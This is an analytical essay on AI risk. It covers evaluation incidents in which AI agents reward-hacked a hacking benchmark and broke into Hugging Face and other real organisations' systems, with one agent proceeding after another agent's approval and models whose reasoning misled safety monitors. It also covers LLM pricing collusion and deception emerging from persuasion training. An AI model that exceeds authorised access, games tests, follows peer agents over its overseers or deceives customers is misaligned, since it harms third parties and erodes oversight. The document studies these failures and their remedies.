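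The agents were looking for answers to the test, which asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one.

Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. Many kept hacking because published material about the test suggested that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

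OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to its own training, which rewards models for completing tasks. Models sometimes earn these rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Some training tasks were broken, so models could not complete them honestly. Cheating increased during one of the training runs for the model that led the break-in.

OpenAI switched off the safeguards in its customers' models for the test because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning also didn't cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

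Afterwards OpenAI locked away the main model and paused some training of models meant for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who may stop a test or approve restarting it, and is training agents to stop when a task is impossible.

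It is hard to tell from outside how much competition contributed. OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June without giving the reasons for it, and is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI along with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, for a total of six days. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The advice not to stop the test came ten days before that period began.

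### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests, had left the connection open. In four of the six runs, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real company.

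In another run, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems.

In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, during one of Irregular's tests. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular said that the same problem had caused incidents at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (separate from the Hugging Face case). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Irregular told all four companies in late July and that the public found out in stages, with Google's incident last.

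Replacing any one of these developers with a more conscientious one would have left the other three exposed. But Irregular could have closed the gap for all four, so the risk was not structural from Irregular's position.

Anthropic first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It changed its mind in a later assessment, which also reported a fourth incident. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

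According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring the company was already producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A company-wide security drive that spring took about 150 engineers off product work, but it overlooked tests run by outside firms.

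Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block an agent's actions as they happen. The company also asks outside testers to confirm that a test has no internet connection and that its tasks are solvable. Prompts should also instruct the agent, "You should not access the internet", rather than make a claim about the connection that may be false.

Commercial pressure can't fully explain such accidents, because a government body that sells no models had one too. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In October, after the summer's repairs, agents in an outside firm's safety test probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff but reached no private data, according to Epoch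 AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

### How the theories fare

These organisations were testing for danger, some of them before releasing a model to anyone. Their accidents are strong evidence against the idea that AI is safe enough when responsible organisations control it, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter who controls it, since a careless developer might never have searched its records or warned the victims.

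The Hugging Face break-in was not a normal accident by Perrow's definition, which requires both complex interactions and tight coupling. The interactions were complex, because OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately but they met through a service for installing software. But the coupling was loose, because staff had about two weeks between the June alert and the break-in and could have switched off the test with little loss. The next accident might meet both conditions if companies come to rely on agents that they can't switch off without halting their own work.

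OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which resembles Perrow's account of accidents. But rare events become likely when a company runs enough tests. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a million runs at that rate would produce about 43. The true rate varies greatly with the setup. The AI Security Institute's, for example, was 10 in 122.

The high-reliability school has a good explanation for 27 June. A carrier crew would stop work over a lost tool, but OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after agents had begun using it to probe the company's network. High-reliability researchers recommend habits like OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, and would expect companies that adopt them to have fewer accidents. However, carrier crews practise with the same aircraft for years, while AI developers get a new model every few months, so some of what the developers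 learn soon goes out of date.

From Sagan's work, we would expect safety measures to cause accidents and organisations to be slow to admit them. Like the bomber at Thule, the tests were meant to warn of danger. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether other clients had been affected. However, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then published evidence against its own first conclusion. This shows better learning than Sagan found in much of the military.

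Vaughan's account partly fits. Developers had seen reward hacking for years, and Anthropic had described milder misbehaviour when it released earlier models. Like the damaged seals, this was a known fault that had not yet caused a disaster. But the companies kept trying to get rid of it, and in February Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. The drift Vaughan described is clearest in the reviewers who dismissed correct warnings.

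Leveson's theory best explains the incidents at Irregular. The tests needed a limit that kept them away from real systems. Anthropic and Irregular each had ways to check this limit, but neither found the open connection before the tests began. Sabin reported in Axios, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the theory is right, more accidents should occur where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins. The October incident, in another outside firm's test, is a small piece of evidence for that.

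James Reason would probably warn against blaming only the on-call staff. Blaming "the misaligned model" can be the same mistake, because it draws attention away from the people who set impossible tasks and left the monitors off.

### When the failing part has a goal

Accident theories were developed for systems with parts such as valves and seals, which don't search for ways around safeguards. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when holes in successive layers of defence line up by chance. An AI agent can search for those holes by trying one layer after another, as human attackers do.

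Unlike a stuck valve, an agent can also weaken the monitoring meant to catch its failures. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Agents can influence one another too. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to attack Hugging Face because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted its approval. Other agents refused to take part.

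The people in organisations have always pursued goals, as AI agents now do. Workers tape down safety switches to finish a job sooner, and Uber's engineers disabled a car's emergency braking system. Accident researchers ask why the job rewarded the shortcut and why nobody noticed, and both questions also apply to AI agents.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that an unwanted goal can result from an ordinary organisational failure, such as not catching flawed training tasks. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get high scores. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

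The same event can therefore be both misalignment and an accident. In the DeepMind scheme, the Hugging Face break-in was misalignment, because its causes included what the agents had learned in training. Anthropic's incidents began more like mistakes, since the models had false information, and became misalignment as the models disregarded evidence that it was false. Both cases were also accidents of the kind Reason and Leveson study.

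Accident theory would be a poor guide to an AI system that was trying to defeat its overseers, because Leveson's kind of control depends on honest feedback. There was little sign of such an effort in these cases. OpenAI's agents tried to fool automatic graders, but the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic found that its models had made no attempt to hide what they did. If a system did conceal its aims from everyone, its developers would need methods designed for adversaries.

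### Can normal accident theory be wrong?

Critics complain that nothing could refute Perrow's theory, because it explains any accident at a complex plant, and a plant without one may just not have had it yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling.

Hopkins later disputed the main example, Three Mile Island, too. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged colleagues to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, a better organisation could have prevented the accident. OpenAI's early warnings also failed to reach the right people, since the leaders who handled the July outage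 did not understand that agents had been exchanging messages.

The objection to the theory's general form is fair, but Sagan showed how to derive testable predictions from it. For AI developers, a useful measure would be the number of serious incidents per million runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing as bad as the four incidents it already knew about. If the incident rate falls steadily at companies with good monitors and strict rules for stopping, even as their models become more capable, that would be evidence against Perrow's theory. A level rate, or incidents caused by the new safeguards themselves, would support it. A falling rate would not guarantee fewer accidents, because a company that halves its rate but does ten times as many runs will have five times as many incidents.

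### Why flying became safe

Commercial aviation has become much safer under similar pressures. Perrow classed flying as both complex and tightly coupled, and US airlines have competed hard on price since Congress deregulated them in 1978. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's worldwide risk of death fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

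This is strong evidence against fatalism about complex technology and the view that competition must erode safety. But airlines compete under rules that bind all of them. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA confidentially, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. Aircraft designs last for decades, so a lesson from one crash can make millions of later flights safer.

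Competition can still do damage when oversight is weak. Boeing rushed the design of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus plane, and US regulators did not fully understand one of the MAX's flight-control systems. Two crashes killed 346 people.

AI developers have adopted some of aviation's habits, such as publishing accounts of what went wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own outside investigators, and OpenAI also chose the dates. Many of the people at risk work elsewhere and never agreed to take part in a test. Lessons carry over only partly from one model to the next. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

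## Harms that build up through ordinary use

OpenAI could trace the break-in at Hugging Face to particular agents on particular days. Other harms can't be traced to a particular event, because every system does what its owner wants and each use does very little damage. Drivers might pay a few cents more for petrol, or voters might read slightly less honest leaflets. The evidence for these small harms is fairly good. Some researchers think such changes could add up until people no longer control their own economies and governments, but they support this mainly with arguments rather than evidence.

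### Prices that nobody agreed on

Rival companies that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Pricing software may be able to keep prices high without any agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that algorithms push prices or profits above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

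Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their main simulations, two programs acted as sellers and repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each kept a table of the estimated profit from each price, given what both sellers charged in the previous round. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table after each result. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

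Each unit cost the sellers 1. Competition would normally have brought the price to about 1.47, while a cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs charged prices in between. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the cartel's, their profits typically reached 70–90%. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The program that undercut usually lost more in later rounds than it had gained in the first. The programs had learned something like the threat of retaliation that holds a human cartel together. But *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), by Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov, argues that high prices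 can also arise because some algorithms stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting pays.

The programs also took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Companies could train their programs in a simulation first, but what the programs learned there might not work against real competitors.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they priced, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Margins rose by about 9% on average at the stations that seemed to have adopted it, but not at those without local competitors. Where two stations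 competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Stations that bought it might have raised their margins anyway. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking at how widely each brand had adopted the software, since a headquarters' decision depends little on one station's circumstances. The study still covers only one market, and the researchers had to infer which stations used the software.

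If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin would add about €1.12 to the price of a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, but ten million such fill-ups would cost them €11 million more in total. Where there are only two stations, either owner could probably bring prices down by switching the software off, so the harm is not structural by the one-agent test. But neither owner has a reason to switch it off, and neither may know that the two programs are keeping each other's prices high.

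Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let them set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano's, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking instructions had a large effect, with higher prices when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war, and Fish and colleagues concluded that this concern helped keep prices high. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market among themselves. A manager who tells an agent to protect profits may not realize that this amounts to fixing prices.

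### Customers, votes and attention

Competition can also affect how honest an AI system is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and checked what else changed. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by another AI model, chose between the messages and gave reasons. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in the more successful of their two methods, on the reasons as well. They then had the trained models compete against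 the untrained ones on new material and used another AI model to check for deception. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The table shows the results of the method that used the audience's reasons. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
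| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A trained model described a watch case as silicone in one sales pitch, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another model raised the death toll from 78 to 80 in a post about a bombing in Pakistan. Populist rhetoric in the campaign messages rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

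The paper's best-known figures are relative changes, which look more dramatic than the absolute ones. For example, the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% is an increase of 189%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

Deception can explain very little of Llama's success in sales, although the word "bargain" suggests that the models won by deceiving. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained. Deception could account for more of Qwen's gain on social media, up to 3.1 of 7.5 points. So the experiment shows that training for popularity can make a model less honest even when dishonesty hardly helps it win. Carelessness is part of the problem, along with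 competition, because a company that checked its pitches and threw out the deceptive ones would lose little to a company that did not.

The simulated audience is a serious limitation because it could not look up a fact, return a product or remember who had misled it. When El and Zou used a second audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of by life stories, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns still rose by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

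El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but the test didn't measure how customers would react once the product arrived.

Users sometimes reward an AI system for behaviour that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. A few users who had sent Claude's messages later regretted it and made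 comments such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Developers train models on user ratings, so a company that relies only on these ratings may make such cases more common. Such cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what people did afterwards. They acknowledge that some people may want to leave decisions to someone else.

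### How small harms could become large

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a catastrophe of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems learn most easily to pursue goals that someone can measure, and these differ from what people want. Reported crimes, for example, are easier to count than actual crimes. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600. If an AI system redesigns the reporting form so that only 400 victims fill it in, reported burglaries fall by a third, but the actual number is still 1,000.

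A police chief would probably notice this today. Christiano fears that AI will become much better at improving the figures while people's ability to tell what is really happening stays about the same. The chief might then rely on other AI systems to check the figures, but those systems would also pursue something measurable, such as the chief's satisfaction with their reports. Companies would make profits on paper, and voters would feel well informed. Millions of AI systems, each pursuing its own measure, would resist attempts to correct course. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

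The second half of his essay describes a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence fail or turn on people all at once. That would be misalignment in the ordinary sense. In the slower story, each system does what its owner asked for, but the owner could not express the real goal in a form the system could learn.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks come from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Accumulative risks come from many lesser harms that gradually weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Chin classifies accumulative risk as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved, and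 thinks managing it would depend heavily on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

Distrust and dependence on AI could make collapse more likely even if shocks became no more frequent. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a financial crash or a large cyberattack, and one shock in 100 leads to collapse. The chance of collapse over ten years is about 1%. If distrust and dependence on AI raise the share of shocks that lead to collapse to one in five, the ten-year chance rises to about 18%. Preventing half of the shocks would lower it to about 10%, while restoring the country's earlier resilience would lower it to about 1%.

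An investigator who looked only at the last step might blame the cyberattack, and would be right that it set off the collapse. Accumulative risk is a large danger only if the damage adds up, and it may not, because people also repair things. For example, a country that has survived one banking crisis may regulate its banks better before the next.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how people might lose control without any attack. One of its authors is David Krueger, who argued that most existential risk from AI is structural. The argument has five main steps:

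1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
2. AI systems will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all of these tasks.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use AI in place of people, even where this reduces human influence.
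4. Institutions that no longer depend on people will gradually stop serving them.
5. When people lose influence in one part of society, they find it harder to keep it in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future. They think this could even lead to extinction, if an economy run by AI left too few resources for people to live on. They also argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, because a company's AI would then serve the company, which might no longer serve people.

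Oil-rich countries give some support to the idea that governments listen to people they depend on. Their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government needs taxpayers less. Norway is only a partial test, because its government still depends on Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers.

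If AI companies replace most workers, people could keep the right to strike but lose much of the leverage it gives them over their government. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. If half of the workers strike, the government loses 30% of its revenue and will want to negotiate. If wage taxes provide only 5% after that replacement, a strike by half of the remaining workers reduces revenue by 2.5%, and the government has much less reason to negotiate.

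Cultures have also depended on their members to work and raise children. A group whose customs prevented this would not have lasted long, so the customs that survived had to be at least tolerable for the people who followed them. If AI did the work, this limit would disappear, and an ideology that was bad for people could spread without weakening the economy that supported it.

The last step in the argument is that these changes reinforce each other. People who lose their wages have less money to support newspapers and political campaigns. Politicians then hear more from companies that want faster automation, and AI systems write more of the articles that argue for it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle inside governments. Human deliberation looks slow, so officials delegate more decisions to AI, and with less practice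 they become less able to question them. People keep their votes and formal authority, but these have less and less effect.

These harms would not be existential merely because AI did most of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way of getting it back. The evidence on petrol prices and sales pitches doesn't bear on either condition, and a regulator could still quickly ban the petrol stations from using the software. The evidence does support the third step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it shows that ordinary competition can make AI systems work against the people they deal with.

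### Owners, advisers and voters

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that someone will still own the companies, the data centres and the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages and give the money to people.

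Human owners would also be the main customers for culture, so they would influence what AI systems produced. People who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. Owners and politicians could ask a truthful AI adviser whether their plans would make them lose power. A president who was told yes would have little apparent reason to go ahead.

This is a good reply to the claim that people lose economic power as soon as they stop working, but it is less convincing about whether people control what they own. Property rights and taxes depend on the state, so the reply works only if the state still protects people, which is one of the things Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Defenders of their argument point to the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends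 them.

The monarchy is a mixed example because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. If AI systems had to fight owners and presidents for control, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

The reply about culture also has a weakness, because people's tastes come partly from the culture around them. If AI systems write most of what people read, they help form the preferences that are supposed to keep AI in check. The Claude study is a small warning, since people rated some of the more worrying conversations highly.

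Advisers would help only if people acted on their advice. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades but have done less than advised, because each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. Advice would work better against a danger that threatened the listener personally. A chief executive who learns that a new system will make her powerless within a year can refuse to install it without waiting for her competitors to agree.

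Refusing to hand decisions to AI could still be expensive. Suppose one company lets AI make all its decisions and grows by 10% a month, while another keeps people in charge and grows by 8%. After five years, the first will be about three times as large as the second. If the smaller company can still find customers, its owners remain rich and in control. If customers all move to the cheaper company, as in the price war among the grid companies, the human managers will have to hand over decisions to AI or go out of business. The argument that people will be disempowered therefore holds only if growing somewhat more slowly is fatal. That may be true in some markets and for countries at war, but a large country at peace can usually afford to be a little poorer.

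Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. This depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that reliably does what its developer wants could still help disempower everyone else. An AI could not do so if it reliably promoted what all people would want on reflection, but nobody has shown how to build such an AI. The two sides would disagree less if they always said whose wishes the AI was supposed to follow.

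### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual AI harm describe people as surprisingly passive, and that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow them down. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI in their work.

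Jedlička also expects countries to respond to AI differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI for its own reasons. Disempowerment would have to overcome all of these barriers to be both global and permanent. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI arrives.

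He is right that these accounts say too little about conflict, which makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely. But his examples show the limits of resistance. The machine-breakers lost, and the screenwriters won partly because the studios still needed them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would not stop production, which is the loss of leverage predicted in the argument for disempowerment. Resistance is therefore most promising while people's work is still needed. Voters can also pass laws at that stage, before governments depend on AI to enforce them.

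### Drift or seizure

Davidson mainly objects that other dangers explain the same outcome better. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave a small group in charge. If a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, it is hard to see why they would compete until they had all lost their power. They could talk to one another, and truthful AI could help them reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

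The guess is based on strong reasoning, not measurement. It is much easier to explain how most people could lose their influence than how everyone could. But for someone without wages or a meaningful vote, it may matter little that a few thousand owners are still in control.

This outcome does not require a coup. Davidson himself notes that owners and officials could end up with nearly all the power without trying to seize it, simply by letting markets take their course. The two routes call for different defences, because audits for hidden loyalties might stop a plot but would not flag an AI system that openly served its shareholders. The two routes should also leave different evidence. If ordinary people lost influence in many countries at about the pace of automation, whatever their leaders were like, that would point to drift. If it happened mainly where leaders were trying to escape elections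 and courts, deliberate seizure would be the better explanation.

Davidson tried to build the best case for how everyone could lose power, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People choose AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Those who worry use AI less and fall behind, while those who hand over more control adopt beliefs that justify it. A growing share of the economy comes to serve goals that no person holds. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts AI would stay that way, because people would be using millions of AI systems to improve alignment.

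He also suggests that people can deal with a gradual problem when it appears, and should work on sudden dangers first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give some reason to start on gradual problems sooner. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6%, and this risk tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity. Even assuming people took practical measures, they put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10%, and did the same for the centralisation of power.

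These figures are opinions, and "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which is much less severe than permanent disempowerment. They suggest that many experts expect serious harm from these sources soon, but not that people will be unable to recover from it. Waiting is reasonable where people can easily reverse a change, as with the software at the petrol stations. Waiting is much riskier where the change removes the means of reversing it, for example if a government replaces the soldiers and officials who could have refused its orders.

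## Whether the framing diverts attention and law

If its critics are right, the actor framing hides these slow, undramatic harms. A hacker makes a better news story than a rise in petrol prices, and prosecutors can charge a hacker. But any resulting bias may be small, or may not affect the people who set budgets and write laws. Psychologists have tested parts of the idea on ordinary people. Surveys of experts, counts of news stories and the wording of laws show more directly which risks get attention, though they seldom show why.

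### Why intended harms seem larger

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people think a harm is bigger when somebody meant it. In one study, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had done it on purpose, and others that it was an honest mistake. Those who read that it was deliberate thought the pay cut was worse, although the employees lost the same amount in both versions.

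The pattern held across several studies, for both monetary estimates and ratings, even when Ames and Fiske gave participants incentives to be accurate. The desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect. The participants were judging a loss that had already happened. An attacker may strike again, which is a good reason to fear one more than a faulty machine, but that reason concerns future harm.

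Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, who rated the harmfulness of actions on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms higher than accidental ones of comparable size. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the other participants did, but rated intentional harms about the same, so the gap between the two was wider for them. Participants may have confused damage with fault when asked how harmful an action was, but this is less of a problem for Ames and Fiske's monetary estimates.

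Ames and Fiske suspect that the effect influences public spending. In *Intent to Harm*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, they say that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism when global warming or malnutrition may do more damage. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments did not examine budgets. They also compared intended harms with unintended ones, which differs from comparing harms caused by villains with harms caused by structures. A company that skips tests to beat a rival is making a deliberate choice, and people may judge the result harshly once they see it that way.

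### Stories about one person

News reports can also affect whom people blame. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic reports, which describe a particular event or person, from thematic ones, which describe a wider trend and its background. According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, people who saw thematic reports tended to hold society responsible and mentioned failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. When reports on poverty showed particular poor people, viewers were more likely to blame the poor.

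Iyengar (1996) argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's heavy reliance on episodic reports leads viewers to blame individuals for problems such as poverty and terrorism, and to overlook what political leaders have done or failed to do. A report on the Uber crash that showed only the operator looking at her phone would probably have the same effect, because viewers would not learn that Arizona had no process for approving tests.

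These experiments measured what people thought after seeing a report, so they can't show that a legislature would pass a different law. Episodic reporting also differs from the actor framing. A report on ten years of cybercrime is thematic even though it is about criminals. A story about one clerk who lost her job to software is episodic, though nobody wished her harm, and journalists often choose such stories to make a structural harm vivid. Iyengar's results on poverty suggest that some viewers would then wonder what she had done wrong.

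### Whether small remedies displace large ones

A third line of research is about remedies. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) contrasts policies that help individuals behave better within the existing rules (the i-frame) with policies that change the rules (the s-frame). Chater and Loewenstein had spent years working on i-frame policies, which include "nudges" such as telling households how much electricity their neighbours use, but they now think this was a mistake. Two large American nudge units ran 126 randomised trials on 23 million people, and the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals.

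Their larger worry is that weak remedies reduce support for strong ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, one of which included policymakers, people became less willing to support a carbon tax after hearing about a possible nudge towards green energy. The nudge seems to have given people false hope of a painless solution, because support for the tax rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In a field experiment in Japan, households that had to report what they did to save energy were also less supportive of a carbon tax than other households.

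The effect is not reliable, however. Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge that a pooled analysis of many studies found only a small drop in support for policies. In Australia and Iran, reading about individual climate solutions did not reduce people's support for systemic ones.

The parallel with AI is also loose, because a nudge leaves the rules unchanged, whereas export controls and compulsory customer checks change what a whole industry may do. Chater and Loewenstein would have to count these as s-frame policies, even though they target malicious people. A closer equivalent of a nudge would be a notice advising people to double-check a chatbot's answers.

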